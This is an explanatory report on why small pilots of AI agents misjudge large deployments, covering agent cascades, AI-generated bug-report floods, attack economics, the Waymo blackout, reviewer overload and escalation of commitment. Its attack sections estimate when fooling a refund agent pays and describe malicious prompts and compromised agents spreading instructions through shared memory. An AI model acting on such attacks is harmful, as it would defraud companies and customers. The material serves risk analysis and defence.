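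The number of agents can change how each one behaves. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running one small model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On one network, a post spread from about 1.6% of the agents to about 73%.

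Baumann and Starnini could predict most of these cascades by questioning single agents, as long as they described the right number of contacts. A company may therefore be able to study some effects of scale cheaply by showing one agent what it would see in a large deployment. But the company has to know which features of that deployment matter. The simulated agents also had no memory of earlier decisions, which real agents often have.

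Some conflicts appear with only a few agents. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only two of them at once. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and groups of larger models in 73%, compared with an expected 31% if each agent had tossed a coin. The models are now old, and the groups differed in more than model size, so this is weak evidence that better models coordinate worse. But the results suggest that a pilot with several agents sharing a resource can reveal conflicts that a pilot with one agent cannot.

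Having agents discuss their work does not reliably correct their errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed debates between agents and found that in 94.9% of those that ended badly, agents failed to recover from or correct a mistake. Sometimes an agent with the right answer gave it up after seeing what the others thought.

Central checking seems to work better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, they amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the results first. But coordination uses computing power that could have gone into the task. Compared with a single agent, teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis that divided easily into parts,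 but up to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depended on one another.

### When early gains become costs for outsiders

Early users of an agent may benefit from systems designed for a slower pace of work. Open-source software is a well-documented example. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, review bug reports and proposed code changes from strangers. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, points out that the effort of contributing used to filter these submissions. The first people to use AI could find a real fault more quickly, which benefited everyone. Once many people use it, maintainers receive more submissions than they can read, and good reports are delayed along with bad ones.

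This happened to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, knows of over 100 reports written with AI that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But so many worthless ones arrived that the project ended its rewards in January 2026. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, describes what Stenberg tried first. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but banned users could open a new account the next day.

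Other projects have similar problems. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which estimated that a quarter of incoming code changes may be "AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI output. The survey is relevant to expansion because it found that the largest projects suffer most and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, has ended its programme for paying contributors.

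Many of these contributions come from people using AI rather than from agents acting alone. An agent that found projects, wrote reports and submitted them by itself would reduce the effort further.

A user has little reason to limit their AI assistant if other users won't limit theirs. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of many assistants using one online service. Each gets more done by sending as many requests as it can, but if most do so, the service slows down for everyone. They had three models write thousands of strategies for games with this kind of conflict, then simulated users who copied whichever approach earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players as a whole did badly.

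In one of the games, a player gets less back from contributing as the group grows. Each player starts with one point and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool, which doubles the points and divides them equally among everyone. Everyone ends up with two points if all contribute, and with one if none do. A player who contributes gets back half a point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64, so players in large groups gain almost nothing from their own restraint.

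### Why comparing users with non-users misses the cost

A company might test its agent by giving it to half of its staff and comparing them with the other half. This works badly when the agent also affects the staff who don't have it.

Suppose the refund agent also claims compensation from a courier for lost parcels. It recovers $10 more per case than staff do without it, but it files so many claims that the courier becomes slower and stricter with everybody, which costs the company $15 per case in both groups. Compared with before the trial, the company is now $5 worse off on each case handled with the agent and $15 worse off on each of the others. The comparison between the groups still shows the agent $10 ahead, so the company gives it to everyone and ends up $5 per case worse off than before the trial.

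More generally, if the agent's direct benefit is b and the shared harm is c, users get b − c and non-users get −c. The difference between the two groups is b, however large c becomes. In a small pilot c may be close to zero, but this comparison would not reveal it in a larger pilot either.

The comparison is even more misleading if users gain at the expense of non-users, as in 3ie's example of farmers and market prices. If the courier pays claims in the order they arrive and the agent always files first, the courier might pay users two days sooner and non-users two days later. The trial would then show a four-day advantage, twice what users had gained.

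The courier's staff belong to neither group, so the company would not measure their extra work. A firm testing an agent that finds software bugs could likewise count every report as output without knowing that a volunteer spent an evening rejecting one of them. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Importance of Infrastructure for Scalable Policy Solutions* lists such spillovers among the main difficulties of scaling a programme. A company can look for them by varying the share of work it gives to agents across whole sites or regions, and by asking the people who receive the agents' output how long they spend dealing with it.

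### When an attack starts to pay

An attack on an agent is worthwhile for a criminal when:

cases × success rate × gain per success > cost of the attack

Suppose it costs $20,000 to develop a way of fooling the refund agent, and the trick works 0.5% of the time and brings in $50 when it does. Even if the attacker could use it on all 3,000 cases in the pilot, it would yield only $750. Over the planned annual volume of a million cases, it would yield $250,000. The attacker breaks even at 80,000 cases, which is about 27 times the size of the pilot but only 8% of the planned annual volume.

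The agent is as easy to fool in the pilot as it is at scale, but nobody has a good reason to try during the pilot. A pilot without attacks therefore provides almost no evidence about how the agent would handle them. A company can pay skilled testers to estimate how often attacks would succeed, but it would still have to guess how many real attackers there will be and how much they will spend.

The break-even point also depends on things the company doesn't control. If ten companies use the same agent, an attacker can develop one trick and try it on all of them, so the attack breaks even at only 8,000 cases per company. Wider permissions can raise the attacker's gain from each success. AI can also reduce the cost of attacking. If developing the trick cost $500 instead of $20,000, even the pilot would be worth attacking.

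Someone who can produce a plausible bug report in minutes may profit from rewards like curl's even if almost every report fails. In an announcement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project concluded that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Ending the rewards removed the financial gain, but money is not the only motive. Neil (2026), a maintainer, suspects in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that many people use AI to submit code because a record of accepted contributions impresses employers.

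Criminals have also targeted deployed agents. In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of companies that had connected it to their customer records. They did not need to trick the agent, because the tokens gave them its access. That access was worth stealing largely because so many companies had granted it, and no single company could have learned this from its own pilot.

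An attacker may reach many agents through something they share. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt can affect every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement can then look like reliability. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one compromised agent could spread bad instructions through shared memory. The false commentary in the simulated market had a similar effect, because anyone who controls a source that all the agents trust can mislead them together.

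### What variety, limits and separation cost

A company can reduce all of these risks, but each measure has a price and some work less well than they seem to.

Using several different models is an obvious defence against correlated failure. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this defence on 15 models that judged whether statements were true. The main comparison read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false statements that both models accepted was almost the same, at 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With a second way of reading the judgements, that share was slightly higher for different families.

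Shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models each accept a share p of false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a given false statement with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate from 20% to about 17% while ρ stays at 0.36 would have the same effect. A company that adds a weaker model for variety may therefore have more shared errors.

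Voting among models also helps less than it would if the models failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined five AI-written versions of each program by majority vote. Reliability rose from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected from independent versions. When one model wrote all five versions, the gain was less than 30% of what was expected. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

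Using several models also leaves less evidence about each one. If the refund company divides its 3,000 pilot cases equally among three models, each handles only 1,000. The 95% upper bound on each model's serious failure rate is about 1 in 333, instead of 1 in 1,000 for a single model handling every case. The company also has to maintain three sets of instructions and retest each model after an update. Still, dividing the work can limit the damage from a flaw that affects only one model, even if the models would be unreliable at evaluating one another.

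Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against assuming that relying on a single algorithm is dangerous just because relying on a single crop is. They doubt that using one algorithm for decisions such as hiring and lending makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere. With agents, a company also has a practical reason to use one model, because it has to find and fix each flaw only once.

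Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. A million refunds a year averages about 114 an hour, so a limit of 200 an hour would stop a runaway error from issuing thousands of refunds before anyone noticed. But if 300 genuine requests arrive each hour after Christmas, the queue grows by 100 an hour. An attacker could also use up the limit to block honest customers. Limits on each customer avoid this problem but are easier to evade, as curl found when banned users opened new accounts.

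Limiting what agents send out can protect outsiders, especially if the company checks the output first. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The organisation that produces the findings then has to pay for the checking it had previously left to maintainers, so some of the apparent savings from the agent disappear.

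Segmentation means dividing agents into groups that do not share data, memory or permissions. If the refund company split its 1,000 agents into ten groups of 100, and failures were correlated within each group but not between groups, the standard deviation of daily failures would fall from about 32 to about 10. An intruder who got into one group would also reach only a tenth of the customers.

The company would have to run ten copies of some systems, and a fraud that one group had learned to recognise could still work on the other nine. Sharing fraud warnings would solve the second problem but give the groups a common data source again, so a false warning could make all ten refuse genuine refund requests. Separating the groups also doesn't protect against a flaw in the model if they all use the same one.

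## Human review when requests multiply

Companies often justify giving an agent more autonomy by keeping people available for the difficult cases. This works well in a pilot, when staff get few requests for help and have time to consider each one. In wider use, requests can arrive faster than staff can answer them, and staff who do keep up may no longer review each one closely.

### The San Francisco blackout

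On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's blog post about the outage, the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

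Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the state commission that licenses driverless taxi services. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the company reports no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stops in which a car could not proceed for at least two minutes without outside help, or about two stops per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly describes these stops as over 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers, not only by dark traffic lights. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, which SFCTA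 puts at 63 or more, someone had to retrieve the car.

The city's records suggest the trouble began before 5 pm. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe how the first fire crew sent to the burning substation, at about 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted over two and a half hours in total, most of it spent on hold, and one took 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number was higher because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

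Most of those reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending the service prevents new trips but does not clear cars that are already stuck. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing in March 2026. At that hearing, a Waymo manager took full responsibility for the gaps in communication. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the same manager as saying "we did not perform well".

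The hotline should have been a backup for cars that the remote staff could not get moving, but the blackout overloaded both at once. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during an emergency without getting an effective response.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The company doesn't say how many of those crossings needed a person's confirmation, so we can't tell from the figure how well the cars would have managed alone. Waiting is reasonable for a single car, because entering a dark intersection at the wrong moment can kill someone, while waiting usually only blocks a lane. It became dangerous when many cars waited at once and some were in the way of emergency vehicles.

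### How a backlog builds up

The number of reviewers needed at any time to keep up is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. If more reviewers are needed than are on duty, the backlog grows until requests slow down or more staff arrive.

Suppose the refund company's two reviewers stop checking every case and handle only the 4% that the agent passes to them, at five minutes each. In the pilot, that is 15 cases a week, or 75 minutes of work. At the planned volume, it is about 770 cases a week, which take 64 of the reviewers' 80 hours.

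Suppose a confusing change to the refund policy doubles the share of cases the agent passes to reviewers. In the pilot this would add 75 minutes of work a week, and the reviewers might not mention it. After expansion they would have 128 hours of work a week and 80 hours to do it in, so the backlog would grow by 48 hours every week. After four weeks about 2,300 customers would be waiting. If the company then corrected the policy, the reviewers would have only 16 spare hours a week, and clearing the backlog would take another 12 weeks.

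### Why thin staffing looks safe

A large operation can normally manage with proportionally fewer spare staff than a small one because, when requests are independent, busy moments in one place tend to be offset by quiet moments in another. If the work requires R people on average, the number needed at any moment typically differs from R by about √R. That is 2.2 people, or 45% of the average, when R is 5, and 7.1 people, or 14%, when R is 50.

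Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The number on duty during the blackout two months earlier may have been different. Outsiders can't calculate the workload without knowing the frequency of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless vehicle companies he asked refused to disclose it.

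The following example therefore uses invented figures, in which each car sends one request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer. The table uses a standard queueing formula, called Erlang C, to find how many staff a fleet needs if fewer than one request in 200 is to wait at all:

| Cars | Average workload | Staff needed | Cars per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 people | 4 | 7.5 |
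| 300 | 5 people | 13 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 50 people | 70 | 43 |

The largest fleet gets the same service as the smallest with nearly six times as many cars per staff member. A company that expanded its fleet gradually would actually make this saving. Its managers could reduce the ratio of staff to cars at every step, find that replies were as fast as ever, and reasonably conclude that they had been overstaffed.

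### When requests arrive together

Those figures hold only if requests are independent, and a blackout makes them correlated because it affects every car in the area at once. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in a blackout and each now sends six requests an hour, while the other 2,200 still send one, for a total of 7,000 requests an hour. Answering them all would take 117 people, but the 70 on duty can answer only 4,200 an hour.

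The backlog would at first grow by about 47 requests a minute, then level off, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not send new requests. If staff answered in order of arrival, the average wait would settle at about 11 minutes, and about half of the cars in the blackout would be standing still at any moment. Cars in cities that still had power would wait just as long, since they share the same staff. A backlog of refund requests would not level off this way, because new customers keep writing in however many others are waiting.

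A staff shortage may not have been the only problem in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause much longer delays than the shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some of the stuck cars were blocking one another. Staff who answered requests one at a time could tell a car to go while the car in front was still blocking it.

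Hiring enough people for the worst hour is expensive. In the example, the company would need 47 more people on duty at all times, who would have little to do on most days. Waymo instead reduced the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. It also added an alert for staff when such requests suddenly increase. If the cars in the example sent two requests an hour instead of six during a blackout, the workload would fall to what 63 people can handle, and the existing staff could just about cope.

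These changes are sensible, but they are specific to dark traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and crews had to tow some of them (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Many people nearby had lost their mobile phone signal. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles, told the station that a car without a signal can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once anyway. In November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported another suspension after several cars failed to get through flooded streets. Neither report establishes that Waymo was short of remote staff, but in both incidents the cause again affected many cars at once.

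Reducing requests also removes some human checks, and the effect on safety depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake. Human checks can also cause mistakes. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who answers every request on time may still approve things they should have refused. Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites older research warning that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. In the Anthropic experiment, busy testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This fits the pattern, though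 the testers may also have been distracted by their other work or failed to recognise the danger.

Psychologists have studied one likely cause, the rarity of errors, in isolation. In a typical experiment, volunteers decide whether each of a series of images contains a target, such as a letter T among many Ls. People miss a larger share of the targets when fewer images contain one, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards.

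Targets this rare occur in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America. A reviewer of a good AI agent may see serious errors much less often.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished between how well people can tell a target from its surroundings and how much evidence people want before they report one. Rarity had no clear effect on people's ability to tell targets apart, but it made them much more inclined to say there was no target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

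The average is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably taught people to expect nothing. Refund reviewers rarely learn straight away whether an approval was correct, so the effect on them may be weaker than in many of the experiments. But targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images in most of the experiments, and larger drops in frequency went with larger shifts, so the effect may be stronger if reviewers see errors less often than that.

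Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. Shorter shifts might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, while one who demands too much evidence may need encouragement to flag doubtful cases, though that would also produce more false alarms.

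Some obvious remedies don't seem to work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that researchers tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also caused more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by planting known targets, though mainly for the kind of target they planted.

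A refund reviewer can look up the order, while a volunteer searching a picture for letters has nothing else to check, so the effect may be weaker for refunds. If it carries over even partly, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors during a pilot than they will later, when errors are rarer. Suppose the refund agent initially drafts a wrong payment in 10% of cases and reviewers miss 15% of those, so 1.5% of cases end in a wrong payment. The company then fixes the agent's common faults until it drafts a wrong payment in only 1% of cases. If reviewers still missed 15% of those, the final error rate would be 0.15%. If they miss 30% because errors have become rare, it will be 0.3%, which is a fifth of the original rate but twice what the company expected.

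### How developers review AI-written code

Software development has the best records of people reviewing AI output at scale, because developers normally submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before accepting it. Much AI-written code seems to get little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from people with no ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members of the project.

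*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor a suitable weight, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so they were already getting less review than others. Even so, human review generally declined as signs of automation increased.

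When people do review AI-written code, they may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. A team that adopts AI may therefore have more requests to review and need more time for each one.

One obvious response is to have AI do the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. But the results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more pull requests. This may be partly because AI reviews create extra work, since 89% of developers checked whether the AI's comments were valid. The survey can't show cause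 and effect, however, and teams with too many pull requests may be the most likely to turn to AI.

### Twice as many changes, but no more reversals

The study by He and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a company can greatly increase its output without an obvious loss of quality. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

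Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less clear how much of the increase in output AI caused, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied each adopter's output by about 1.5.

The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. In the queue model, the backlog then keeps growing unless reviewers work faster or some changes skip review. The company responded mostly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

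The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Since the total had tripled, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and his colleagues found no sign that this had led to more faulty code at the company. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, which means undoing it after it has become part of the product, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

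This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Some of the lost human review may have contributed little, especially approvals without comment, and the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people would have missed. The study can't separate these explanations because human review fell and automated review rose at the same time. The company was also unusually well placed to succeed because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

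Failures can increase even when the share of work that is reversed stays the same. If output triples, so does the number of reversals. For individual developers, He and colleagues estimate that all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, reversals by 1.4 and bug fixes by 2.6. Without the company's records of reported faults, they could not tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

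Developers also revert only the faults they notice and choose to undo. They may instead fix a fault with a new change, or leave it in place because other code depends on it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to understand may only slow down whoever has to change it later. Because reviewers help find faults, less human review could reduce reversals without improving the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

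Rare, serious failures would barely affect the measure even if developers reverted every one. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes for ordinary reasons and another 1 in 10,000 because they cause serious failures. If serious failures doubled, the share of reverted changes would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. The refund company would have the same problem if it judged its reviewers by the share of refunds it later corrected, because a doubling of large payments to fraudsters would be hard to notice among thousands of small corrections.

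## How a successful pilot commits an organisation

By the time a company notices serious failures after expansion, the pilot's success may have made it harder to act on them. Managers have recommended the agent to the board, other departments have built plans around it, and some of the staff who used to do the work may have left.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a related problem, escalation of commitment, in which people invest too much in a course of action they chose after learning that it is going badly. Their experiments help explain how managers might react to the first serious failures at scale. They explain less about the pilot itself, because nearly all of them begin with a choice that turned out badly, whereas a pilot that leads to expansion has succeeded.

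### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw published the classic experiment in 1976, in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He asked 240 undergraduates to imagine managing a company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million for research and development, and all of it had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Participants then saw five years of results and received another $20 million to split between the divisions however they liked.

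Half of the participants made the first decision themselves, while the others read that somebody else had made it. Half learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and half learned the reverse. On average, they gave the previously chosen division roughly these amounts out of the $20 million:

| Who made the first decision | Chosen division did badly | Chosen division did well |
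|---|---|---|
| The participant | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Somebody else | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

An even split would be $10 million, so only people who had picked a failing division themselves gave it more than half. Staw attributed this to self-justification. People who feel responsible for a bad result want to show that their original decision was sound, and more money might still make it a success.

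After bad news, people who had chosen the division themselves gave it $3.6 million more than people who hadn't. A struggling division may need money more than a healthy one, which could explain why bad news led to larger allocations, but it can't explain this difference because the division's need was the same whoever had chosen it.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's task to 365 people and found no escalation. People who had made the first decision allocated about as much as those who had not, after both good and bad news. People gave slightly more to the division chosen in that decision when it had done well than when it had done badly. The paper describes this as consistent with Staw's results, but Staw's participants had on average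 given more after bad news.

The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, so the failure is hard to dismiss, but it isn't conclusive. An effect that appears in only one of four conditions is harder to detect than a simple difference between two groups. Staw had also asked the people who made the first decision to justify it in writing, which may well have strengthened their attachment to it. Białek and colleagues left that step out.

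Earlier attempts had also given mixed results. One found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none in marketing decisions, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt ran two more experiments in 2022, which FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, classes as mixed, with no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first. Most recently, the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported "partial support" for Staw.

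Being responsible for a decision therefore probably makes some people persist with it, but the effect is too unreliable to assume in any particular company. Research on how to prevent escalation has also produced unreliable results. For example, FORRT lists a failed replication of a well-known 1992 experiment.

In a 2012 meta-analysis of decades of research, *Cleaning up the big muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues found that several distinct factors contribute to escalation. Having preferred the chosen option from the start had a small effect, which they judged too weak to explain the influence of responsibility. However, escalation was no stronger in studies where participants had made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned it to them. This is also a problem for the responsibility explanation, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points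 out.

### Real money and real projects

Most of these experiments used invented companies and imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* instead had people play simplified poker against a computer for a cash bonus. At each stage, players could spend points to reveal another card or leave the round and keep their remaining points. The points required doubled each time, from 10 to 160.

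In the first of three experiments, 51 players played 100 rounds, and the computer made the opening investments in half of them. Players were more likely to keep investing after their own decisions than after the computer's, even after accounting for their chance of losing. The effect recurred in the other two experiments, which also measured whether players had liked the initial investment. Players even reinvested more often after their own decisions than after the best possible decisions by an algorithm. Having spent more did not by itself keep them in the game, since they left more often at later stages, when each card cost more.

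In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) tested whether people hold on to something because of the effort or money they have already put into it. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a plainly better one. Some 23% kept the worse ticket, so the experiment shows a real bias, though most participants avoided it. About a third of the effect came from the ordinary tendency to value things more once we own them.

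People may be especially reluctant to abandon IT projects they have already spent money on. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) combined 20 experiments and found that money already spent had a large effect on decisions to continue. The projects were imaginary, and the effect was stronger when they involved IT. The effect also varied between experiments by more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one project.

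Evidence from actual projects is scarcer. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of information systems projects escalate to some degree. The projects that escalated had worse results. But the auditors already knew how the projects had turned out, and a decision to continue looks less reasonable once a project has failed.

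The survey also found that closeness to completion was especially good at distinguishing projects that escalated from those that did not. Conlon and Garland found something similar in experiments published in 1993. They varied the money spent separately from the share of the project finished, and only progress mattered. A rollout gives managers a very visible measure of progress. If the refund agent is already running in eight of ten regional offices, finishing the last two may seem natural even if results from the first eight are poor.

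Meyer (2012) notes in *Early termination of failing projects* that escalation experiments usually describe a simple project at a single moment. Real projects involve many people and a series of reports, and someone who wants to stop the project may get several chances to persuade the others.

### When people persist and when they stop

How a company words the choice to continue or stop a project can affect what people choose. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, asked people to imagine managing a $10 million project to hide aircraft from radar. When half the money is spent, a competitor launches a better product. In one version, the project ends unless the manager acts to release more money. In another, the money is already available and the project continues unless the manager acts to stop it.

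Across four experiments with 776 participants, people were more willing to continue when continuing required action, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. In the first experiment, average willingness to continue was 57 out of 100 when continuing required action and 40 when it didn't. Feldman and Wong suggest that bad news makes people want to do something, so they favour whichever option looks like action. However, all four experiments used the same scenario, and Feldman and Wong caution against applying the result to real decisions without more research.

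Other people's opinions may also encourage persistence. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), people read about a chief executive who had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. They rated an executive who finished it anyway as more honest and caring than one who gave up. In a second experiment, 602 people saw whether another participant had supposedly chosen to continue or stop, and could then entrust that person with money. On average, they handed over 60% of their money to someone who had continued and 47% to someone who had stopped.

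If colleagues react the same way, a manager who stops a failing rollout may save the company money but lose some of those colleagues' trust. It is less clear whether managers anticipate this. Dorison and colleagues found that people were no more likely to continue when they knew others would see their choice. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that they were more likely to continue, but in a different task, and the researchers had not predicted that result.

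Some professionals handle bad news well. In *De-escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration* (1990), Garland, Sandefur and Rogers asked petroleum geologists whether they would pay for another well in an oil field where earlier ones had been dry. The more dry wells there had been, the less willing the geologists were to continue and the lower they estimated the chance that the next well would produce oil.

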